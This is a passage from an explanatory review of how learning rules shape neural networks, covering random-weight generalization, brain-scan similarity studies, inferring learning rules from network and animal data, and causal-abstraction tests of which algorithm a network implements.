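*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a general result about networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. Madhow and Wang call this random draw the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it has no preference for simple solutions. Suppose a network $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep can compute the correct function, and we train a larger one, $W$ wide and $D$ deep. Copying the small network into the large one requires fixing only the weights leading into $w$ units per layer, or about $wWD$ weights. The rest can take any value. If each weight has $q$ possible values, the fraction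 of all weight settings that compute the correct function is at least about $q^{-wWD}$.

A setting that gives wrong answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random training examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Such settings become rare compared with the correct ones once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{wWD \log q}{n}$$

Madhow and Wang credit this kind of argument to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) and extend it to weights that vary continuously, which adds roughly another factor of $d$. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about nine million weights. If a smaller network with ten units per layer is enough for the task, $wWD$ is only 100,000, so the amount of data needed depends much more on the small network than one would expect from the number of weights.

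They also allow for corrupted training labels, but this guarantee can be very weak. If a fixed fraction $c$ of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error rate is about $Wc$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of its labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether a network needs SGD to generalize. Their method, Guess & Check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until the network classifies all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of images given between 2 and 32 training examples. A network of this size can fit those examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the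 guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by SGD, and wider guessed networks did better than narrower ones. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training images, those that generalize well fill much more of the space of weights than those that generalize badly.

The result depends on comparing only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling their weights. Guessed networks usually have a higher training loss than SGD-trained ones, even when both classify every training image correctly. Chiang and colleagues report that SGD would have done much better without this matching. So even in their experiments, SGD has an advantage over random guessing, because it reliably reaches low-loss solutions.

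Guessing is also impractical for larger datasets. If each guess classified every image by coin toss, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average. For 100 to 1,000 images in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues switched to two methods that improve the weights step by step without gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random settings near the best one so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since neither method samples evenly from the networks that fit the data. The results do suggest that generalization doesn't require gradients, at least on this scale.

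According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Peleg and Hein later challenged Chiang and colleagues' result and pointed to confounding factors in the protocol. They found that guessed networks generalized worse than those trained by gradient descent, especially when the networks were wide. Extra width helped gradient descent but not guessing.

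Alexander and colleagues then proved that guessing can be worse. They studied matrix factorization, in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices. The true table has a simple structure (low rank), so a good learner can fill in the unmeasured entries. As the factorization gets wider, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the measurements, probably because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent, so measuring some gives almost no information about the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well on this kind of problem.

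They also proved that guessing improves with depth, and eventually becomes perfect, if the network is linear and its weights are suitably normalized. Their experiments showed both effects, while gradient descent did well throughout. The theorem about width covers linear networks and those with an activation function such as tanh, but not the ReLU networks that Madhow and Wang study. Even if it did, the two results would be compatible, because Madhow and Wang's error bound grows in proportion to the width, so their guarantee also disappears if a network gets wider without getting more data.

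*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$, across several standard networks and datasets. $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ is the probability that training with SGD or a variant ends at $f$, and $P_{\text{B}}(f \mid S)$ is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$. If the two were always equal, SGD would add no bias of its own. They were closely correlated, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias in these networks, and treats differences between optimizers as second-order effects.

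The learning rule can still matter a lot, even if its effect is usually secondary. In Dragutinović and colleagues' task with seven sources, SGD generalized and a simplified Muon did not. The claim that any reasonable method will do is therefore too strong, even for the outputs of small networks.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about the steps inside a network. The counting argument shows that many different weight settings compute the same function. If anything, it suggests that most of the resulting networks are untidy inside, since weights the function doesn't need can take any value.

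### Comparing learning rules with human brain scans

Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis to compare the internal representations of two systems, such as a neural network and a brain area. For each pair of images, they measure how differently the network responds to the two, usually as one minus the correlation between its activation patterns, and they do the same for the brain area. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. It is high if the pairs that differ most for the network also differ most for the brain area.

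*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used this method to compare four learning rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). Predictive coding changes weights to reduce local prediction errors, and STDP changes a connection according to which of the two units fires first. Each rule trained the same small convolutional network on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The brain data came from functional MRI scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. The table shows the scores for V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later area that responds to objects.

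| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Similarity to V1 | Similarity to LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The untrained network scored highest at V1, and Leutenegger concluded that architecture mattered more there than the learning rule. At LOC, every trained network except the one using feedback alignment clearly beat the untrained one, but no rule clearly beat another. All the scores are very low, partly because the scans are noisy. At V1, one person's data scored only 0.051 when compared with the average of the other two.

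Leutenegger's later paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), undermined the V1 result by finding that it depended on image size. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the brain comparison used images 224 pixels wide. The untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the backpropagation-trained network at 224 pixels, but this lead vanished at 32 pixels. Each image's average brightness alone scored 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained network.

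In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) then traced the lead to a data-processing choice. Some voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain) respond more strongly than others to almost any image. Researchers can subtract this profile, which the images share, or leave it in. Suppose two images produce the patterns $(1, -2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2, -1)$ in three voxels. Their correlation is −1. Adding a shared profile of $(6, 0, -6)$ to both gives $(7, -2, -5)$ and $(5, 2, -7)$, which have a correlation of 0.85. The comparison then mostly reflects how strongly each image activates the shared profile, which in V1 depends on the image's contrast.

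Of 28 analyses of the original scans, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. Leutenegger then analysed a larger dataset with eight people. With that dataset's standard processing, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Leaving the shared profile in gave the untrained network a lead of 0.116, as Leutenegger had predicted, and it led in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength turned this lead into a deficit of 0.009.

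Another method, ridge regression, learns to predict each voxel's response from a network's activations. By this method, the network trained with backpropagation predicted responses better than the untrained network in both datasets. In the original dataset, it also predicted V1 better than networks trained with the other three learning rules. However, a simple map of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. The main ridge analysis was not blind, because Leutenegger already knew some of the results when running it.

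The LOC result is somewhat more robust. The network trained with backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network in all 36 combinations of analysis choices, and clearly higher in 20. But none of six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, clearly outscored its untrained version in all four of the analyses that Leutenegger tested most carefully.

A high similarity score shows that a network and a brain area treat roughly the same images as alike, but not that they do so in the same way, let alone that they learned by the same rule. When average brightness scores as well as a whole network, the measure is too coarse to tell learning rules apart.

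### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that how a network reaches a solution can matter a great deal. They studied networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and producing the pixel's colour as output. Because one picture covers the network's whole range of inputs, every hidden unit's activation can also be displayed as a picture.

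One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked one or more parents from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layered architecture from new random weights, using SGD, to draw the same skull.

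The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to different features, such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the SGD-trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns, and changing a weight usually distorts the picture.

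Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one concept, such as the shape shared by the two sides of a face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that these representations may harm generalization, creativity and further learning.

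The difference between the two skulls seems real. The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the activations along different axes or used only ReLU units, and two other Picbreeder images showed the same contrast. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate but published the full set. The evidence for large language models is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that the model used different algorithms for the two questions. A single adding procedure could also produce this result if the model represented the numbers less clearly in one of the questions, and they did not look inside GPT-3 to check.

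The skull comparison also can't tell us how much of the difference comes from SGD, because several other things changed too:

- **Goal:** Picbreeder users had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting. SGD had to match a finished picture.
- **History:** The evolved network grew from smaller ones and kept useful patterns from its ancestors. The SGD-trained network started at full size with random weights.
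- **Selection:** People saw whole images and chose which to breed from, so they may have favoured networks whose offspring varied in sensible ways. SGD only received the errors in each pixel's colour.

Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is as much about the objective and the search path as about the learning rule. They expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder as SGD when they pursue a single fixed objective, and they think a more open-ended use of SGD might produce less of it. The volume argument also suggests that the search path matters. If orderly networks are a small minority of those that can produce the skull image, a method that goes straight from random weights to that image is unlikely to find one.

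### Separating search from learning

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, changed the path in a different way, by first running an evolutionary search over activations instead of weights. For each training image, the search changed the activations at one point in an untrained network, kept the versions that led to better classifications, and moved on to the next point. They then used gradient descent to train a network's convolutional layers to reproduce the activations the search had found. Those layers never received the gradient of the classification error.

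The resulting networks approached the performance of ordinary SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but their representations developed differently during training. This is evidence that gradient descent can reach different solutions when given different intermediate goals. Because the objective changed as well, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the search path. The networks that learned the activations also had three times as many convolutional layers per block as the network used for the search, although Vegesna and Dahal trained SGD networks of several depths for comparison.

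To isolate the learning rule's effect, researchers would need to keep the architecture, starting weights, data and objective the same and change only the rule. They would tune each rule's learning rate separately, train until the networks performed equally well, and repeat the experiment with many sets of starting weights. They could then compare the networks' answers to new inputs and use interventions to test how each network computes them.

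Two further experiments would help separate the effects of the learning rule and the search path in the skull example. One would use SGD to train the layered network to draw each of the skull's ancestors in turn, keeping the weights from one picture to the next. If this produced an orderly network, the path would explain much of the difference. The other would start the layered network from random weights and evolve it through random changes and selection, with only the finished skull as its target. If that produced an orderly network, the learning rule would be the more likely explanation.

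Leutenegger's comparison of four rules comes closer to the ideal than the skull experiment because it used the same architecture and training images for each rule. But the rules reached very different accuracies. Feedback alignment and STDP also started from larger random weights, and backpropagation trained the final layers of the STDP and predictive coding networks. Kumar and colleagues matched the outputs almost perfectly but let the goal and history vary. Cao and colleagues' study of plants and animals comes closest because it compared rules at equal training error, but its networks were small and linear, so its results may not hold for larger ones.

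## Whether the learning rule can be inferred from the trained network

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses to change its synapses. Neuroscientists would like to infer it from measurements of a learning brain. Artificial networks are a good place to test whether this is possible, because researchers can measure every unit exactly and check the answer against the rule they used in training. A post from the Stanford AI Lab points out that a method that fails on artificial networks is very unlikely to work on a brain.

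### Sorting a thousand networks by learning rule

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks with ten architectures on four tasks. The tasks involved images and sounds, and some required learning without labels. Each network used one of four learning rules: SGD with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment or information alignment. Information alignment is like feedback alignment, but its feedback weights also change during training.

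The researchers measured each layer's weights as the counterpart of synaptic strengths, and its activations as the counterpart of firing rates. They also measured the change in activity between the layer's inputs and outputs, which corresponds to recording from pairs of connected neurons. They summarized these measurements with 24 statistics, such as averages and medians, and tracked each statistic through training. They then tested whether simple classifiers could identify the learning rule from these trajectories, without information about the architecture or the objective.

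The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It rarely picked the wrong learning rule on test data, whereas guessing would be wrong three quarters of the time. All three kinds of measurement worked about equally well. When the classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse Adam with SGD.

Real recordings are much less complete, so Nayebi and colleagues also tested the random forest with fewer measurements. For a given number of time points, it did better when the points were far apart in training. Weights were the most reliable measurement when time points were scarce. The researchers then added random noise and sampled only some of the units, testing whether the random forest could distinguish just feedback alignment from information alignment in one architecture. In this test, activations were the most reliable measurement, and noise could make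 weight measurements ineffective even with several thousand synapses. The Stanford AI Lab post therefore recommends recording the activity of several hundred neurons at wide intervals during learning.

The four rules also differ in how well they train networks, so the classifier might be detecting performance instead of the rule. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) suggested that statistics such as the size of the weights might just predict accuracy, in which case researchers could compare accuracies and skip the other measurements. The reviewer asked for a test on networks with exactly the same accuracy. The published paper includes a control at matched performance, but only for two of the four rules, SGD with momentum and information alignment.

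A supplementary result that another reviewer quoted suggests the objection has some merit. A linear classifier could separate feedback alignment from the other rules using any of the three measurements. It could also separate the top-performing rules from one another using weights or activity changes, but not always using activations. Differences in performance may therefore explain some of the classifier's success with activations, which are the easiest of the three to record in a brain.

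The reviewers also doubted that the method would carry over to brains. The study left out Hebbian rules because they learn too slowly or not at all on these tasks, but many neuroscientists most want to distinguish Hebbian rules from gradient-based ones. An animal starts with inherited connections instead of random weights, and it has already learned to see before any experiment begins. A classifier trained on four rules can also only assign a network to one of those four.

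### Why other rules can look Hebbian

A more direct approach is to watch how synapses change, but changes that look Hebbian don't establish that the brain uses a Hebbian rule. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) shows that weight decay can make the updates of almost any rule look Hebbian. Such changes therefore don't rule out error-driven learning, though researchers often treat them as evidence against it.

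The unit from the one-point example, with input $(2, 1)$ and target 5, shows why. Suppose gradient descent trains it with a weight decay of strength 1. The weights stop changing at $(1.67, 0.83)$, where the output is 4.17. The decay keeps the output below the target, leaving an error of 0.83. This error pushes the weights up by $0.83 \times (2, 1) = (1.67, 0.83)$, and the decay pulls them down by the same amount. A Hebbian update would be $4.17 \times (2, 1)$, which points in the same direction as the error-driven push.

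The argument also works for a whole layer and for any learning rule. Suppose a layer turns activations $\mathbf{a}$ into $\mathbf{b} = W\mathbf{a}$, and its weights change by

$$\Delta W = g - \gamma W$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the decay and $g$ is the learning signal, meaning the change that the rule would make without decay. At equilibrium the average change is zero, so the average learning signal must equal $\gamma W$. It therefore points along the weights themselves. To compare it with the average Hebbian update, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^\top]$, we multiply the matching entries and add them up:

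$$\langle \gamma W, \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^\top] \rangle = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{b}^\top W \mathbf{a}] = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert^2] \geq 0$$

The result is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the layer never responds. The derivation doesn't depend on how the rule computes $g$. Koplow and colleagues also show that the overlap stays positive away from equilibrium, as long as the average weight change is small enough relative to the decay.

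Only the learning signal looks Hebbian, because the full update also includes the decay and averages zero at equilibrium. An experimenter would be misled only if they measured the learning signal separately from the decay. Koplow and colleagues think this is plausible in a brain, because the signal probably travels as fast electrical activity, while decay would be a slower biochemical process, such as the shrinking of synapses.

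They tested the prediction on small networks that learned to imitate another network with random weights. The table shows the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update at the end of training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The column headings give the strength of the weight decay.

| Learning signal | Fully connected, 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Transformer, 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
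|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Adam | −0.02 | 0.66 | Collapsed | −0.02 | 0.99 | Collapsed |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random signal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

"Collapsed" means the decay shrank the weights to zero. The random signal came from a fixed random network, so the network being trained could not learn anything from it, but the updates still came to look partly Hebbian. This is less surprising given that Koplow and colleagues chose the sign of each random update to push the size of the weights toward a target. Direct feedback alignment had a similarity of 0.45 in the fully connected network even without decay, so decay is not the only source of the resemblance.

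The resemblance holds in only one direction. When Koplow and colleagues trained a network with Oja's rule to classify photographs, by the end of training its updates were unrelated to the supervised gradient.

### When the sign reverses

Noise can make the same rules look anti-Hebbian. Suppose the unit's target is 5, but random disturbances to the weights make its output 6 half the time and 4 the other half. Gradient descent then changes the weights by −1 or +1 times the input, while a Hebbian rule would change them by 6 or 4 times the input. Multiplying the paired coefficients gives −6 and +4, which average −1, so the gradient descent update points against the Hebbian update on average.

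With both noise and decay, the sign depends on which is stronger. Koplow and colleagues predict that the boundary lies where the decay is proportional to the variance of the noise, and their experiments with SGD on a small network matched this prediction. They saw the same trend with Adam, but had trouble reproducing the noise effect in classification tasks or outside the last few layers of much larger networks. Some layers of larger networks also looked anti-Hebbian despite strong weight decay. Koplow and colleagues suspect these layers were not near equilibrium, but have no theory of when this happens.

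Koplow and colleagues think Hebbian plasticity almost certainly occurs widely in the brain. Their result also depends on synapses decaying somewhat like weights in an artificial network, though the derivation still works if each neuron has its own decay rate. A Hebbian-looking change is therefore weak evidence about the learning rule when synapses are close to equilibrium. It is stronger evidence early in learning, when the decay and the learning signal are far from balanced, but even then they sometimes saw Hebbian alignment rise temporarily under SGD.

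### Inferring a rule from the choices of mice

Another approach uses only behaviour. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, analysed data from mice learning a new task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side, earning a reward if it was correct. The model gives the probability of choosing right as

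$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_s s + w_b)}}$$

where $s$ is the contrast of the pattern, positive on the right and negative on the left. The weight $w_s$ measures how strongly the pattern affects the choice, and $w_b$ is a bias toward one side. These two weights describe the mouse's behaviour and do not correspond to particular synapses.

Earlier studies usually assumed a formula for how such weights change. A common choice is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule whose basic form here is

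$$\Delta \mathbf{w} \propto \pm \, r \, (1 - p) \, \mathbf{x}$$

where $r$ is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice, and $\mathbf{x}$ contains $s$ and a constant 1 for the bias. The sign is positive for a choice of right and negative for left. This rule learns most from surprising successes and nothing from errors. Liu and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that takes the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the reward, and outputs the change in weights. They trained it to make the mice's actual choices as probable as possible. A second version used a recurrent network, which can also draw on earlier trials.

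In simulations, the method recovered REINFORCE, and more data made the recovery more accurate. When the simulated rule depended on earlier trials, only the recurrent version recovered this dependence. For mice whose data was not used to fit the models, both versions predicted choices better than REINFORCE. The total log-likelihood, where higher is better, was −60,576 for REINFORCE, −60,360 for the version without memory and −59,892 for the recurrent one. The improvements are statistically significant but small, at about 0.4% and 1.1%.

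The inferred rule changed the weights differently after correct choices and errors. Updates after errors made the mouse less accurate. For example, if a mouse chose left when the pattern was on the right, it became slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. Forbidding these harmful updates made predictions much worse. The updates also differed between the two sides and were larger after a run of rewarded trials, and they depended on earlier trials as well as the previous one.

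The harmful updates may not be part of learning. Liu and colleagues mention that mice might instead tend to repeat their choices or forget what they have learned, or that the model might not match how mice decide. Such a mismatch could matter, because the method did much worse in simulations where choices depended on products of the inputs. Many different rules can also fit the same choices about equally well. Across random seeds, the inferred rule varied somewhat in its details but kept its main features. The researchers also pooled data from many mice, and in a simulation that mixed animals with different rules, the method recovered an intermediate rule. A rule for how behaviour changes is not enough to infer how synapses change, because many synaptic rules could produce the same behaviour.

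### Snapshots, trajectories and perturbations

How much researchers can infer about the learning rule depends on when they measure the network and whether they can intervene. In the one-point example, sign descent (the simplified form of Adam) starting from $(1, 0)$ ends at the same weights as gradient descent starting from $(0, 0)$.

| | Gradient descent from (0, 0) | Sign descent from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
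| After training | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Halfway through training | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| After retraining with a target of 10 | (4, 2) | (3.67, 2.67) |

We cannot use the finished weights to tell which of the two rules trained the network unless we also know the starting weights. But we can still exclude some rules. For example, Oja's rule does not use the target, so it could not have produced the weights $(1, -1)$ from two inputs that tend to rise and fall together. The trained network can also contain hints about its learning rule, such as the extreme activations that Adam helps to produce in some transformers, but parts of the architecture can cause these too.

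A training trajectory is more informative than the final weights because it shows the steps that led to them. In this example, the weights halfway through training are already enough to tell the two rules apart. We still need to know the input to interpret the steps, and steps recorded near equilibrium may mostly reflect decay and noise.

Researchers can use a controlled perturbation to restart learning under conditions they choose. When the target rises to 10, the two rules start from the same known weights and reach different ones, so researchers can tell the rules apart without knowing the original starting weights. This works only if the perturbation makes the rules change the weights differently. If the input were $(1, 1)$, both rules would change the two weights equally, and no new target would separate them.

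Brain–machine interfaces make such experiments possible in animals. A decoder turns recorded neural activity into an output such as cursor movement, and experimenters can change the decoder and record how the activity adapts. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compares the observed change in activity with the changes predicted by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. In simulations of a simple linear network, this comparison identified the correct rule as long as the feedback weights assumed for supervised learning differed enough from the decoder's weights. Because the method only picks the better of these two candidates, it would select one even if the brain used neither.

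## When a procedure counts as one the network itself uses

A learned algorithm is as hard to identify as a learning rule. Every correct procedure for addition gives the same sums, so a network's correct answers don't reveal which procedure it carries out. Philosophers of language argued over a similar problem about grammar long before interpretability research existed, and one of their answers closely resembles the tests researchers now run on networks.

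### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different systems of grammar. Both systems allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Quine says that both systems fit every boy's speech, because both describe it truly, but that each system guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

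Both systems also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them in this strict sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* similarly notes that equations from physics describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that native speakers have one particular grammar in mind, even though they can't state it, and that linguists should try to find it. Quine asked what evidence could favour that grammar over another that allows the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help until we know what would make either one real.

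Cain (2005) writes in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics* that Chomsky tends to reply that evidence underdetermines theories in every science, so linguistics is no worse off. Cain thinks this misses the point, because he reads Quine as claiming that there is no fact about which grammar is right, not just that the evidence is incomplete. But Quine's paper is less sweeping. In it, Quine asks for explicit criteria and allows that good ones might convince him. He even suggests looking at which transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to accept.

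His strict sense of guidance is not much use for neural networks, because most can't state anything and a language model's description of its own method may be wrong. The relevant notion here is the intermediate one, so it needs a criterion.

### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans supplied one in 1981. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so *Fa* means that John is bald. One speaker might have a hundred separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another might have twenty, one for each word, which work together whenever two words form a sentence. Both speakers understand every sentence in the same way, but damage and new learning affect them differently:

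| | A hundred separate dispositions | Twenty interacting dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hundred sentences | Complete | Complete |
| After losing one disposition | One sentence is lost | All ten sentences with a particular word are lost |
| After learning a new name from one sentence | Only that sentence is understood | All ten sentences with the new name are understood |

Evans proposed that the second speaker, but not the first, has tacit knowledge of twenty rules. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, distinguishes two readings of such a claim. The speaker might implicitly believe the rules, or the rules might only describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright associates the second reading with Evans. This reading is also easier to apply to a neural network, because researchers can look for dispositions without deciding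 whether the network believes anything.

Another philosopher, Martin Davies, made the criterion explicitly causal. A speaker tacitly knows the rule for *a* if a single internal state helps cause the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain *a*. More generally, if a theory uses one rule to derive several results, a speaker must have one state that helps produce all of them to tacitly know the theory. Two speakers can differ in this way even if neither ever suffers damage or learns a new word.

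Interpretability researchers already damage networks to get evidence about which procedure they use. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answers until Zhong and colleagues removed most of the networks' circles.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Researchers can also change a state instead of destroying it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a network as having a causal structure if it satisfies statements about what would happen under interventions. In a small example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network that processes true-or-false inputs outputs −1.2 for the pair (false, true), which counts as false. Changing one hidden unit from −0.34 to 1.34 during the run changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true. Setting the matching variable to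 true in the hypothesized algorithm has the same effect.

An interchange intervention replaces a value inside a network with the corresponding value from another run of the same network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain this with a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They hypothesize that the network first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $c$.

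To test this, we can run the network on (4, 5, 9) and record the activations at $L$. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones. If $L$ holds $a + b$, its value is now 4 + 5 = 9. The rest of the network still adds the 3, so the output should be 12. If $L$ holds $b + c$, its value is now 5 + 9 = 14 and the rest of the network adds the 1, so the output should be 15.

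An output of 15 would refute the hypothesis, but 12 would not prove it. The table gives the output for several things $L$ might hold, assuming the rest of the network supplies whatever is missing. The network runs on (1, 2, 3) each time, and the column headings show where the inserted state comes from.

| What $L$ holds | (4, 5, 6) | (4, 5, 9) | (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 | 13 |
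| $b + c$ | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ only | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| $c$ only | 9 | 12 | 12 |

Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) in their illustration. This input doesn't separate the three sums, because each digit is 3 larger than in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6. The input (4, 5, 9) separates $a + b$ from the other sums but not from $c$ alone. The input (4, 6, 9) separates all six possibilities.

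### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Researchers write the hypothesized algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for how each depends on others. They pair each variable with its own group of units in the network, and choose a mapping that translates the activations of those units into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables always have the same effect as the matching interventions on the network. For the adder, with $S$ as the variable $a + b$, this requires

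$$\text{Network}_{L \leftarrow L(x')}(x) = \text{Algorithm}_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x)$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The left side is the network's output on $x$ after receiving the state at $L$ from its run on $x'$. The right side is the algorithm's output after the same swap. A full test also covers the location that holds $c$. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to states recorded during a run that was itself under intervention, so researchers can test several steps in combination.

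Three digits allow a thousand possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of inputs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain words that interact, such as "every", "no" and "not", and a tree-shaped procedure determines the correct labels. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, got 88.5% of the test examples right, and a simpler recurrent network got 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based model partly followed the tree-shaped procedure, while the recurrent network showed no sign of doing so. This is the kind of evidence Quine asked for.

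### Several algorithms that pass the same tests

More than one hypothesis can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing hypotheses in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

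Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual orders of investigation. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The network contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on its own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms, and both passed with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 different mappings onto the network between them.

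The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate how many algorithms compete. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm twice if it maps onto different units. They also test each circuit in isolation, which shows that it could compute XOR alone but not that the full network depends on it. In Quine's terms, many of these circuits might only fit the network's behavior. The two algorithms with perfect scores are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test on the full network.

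The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but think someone would have to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to edit a model. But it doesn't show which procedure the network uses, and someone who relies on the wrong one may make bad predictions about how the network will behave when it is damaged or given new inputs.

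### When the mapping does the work

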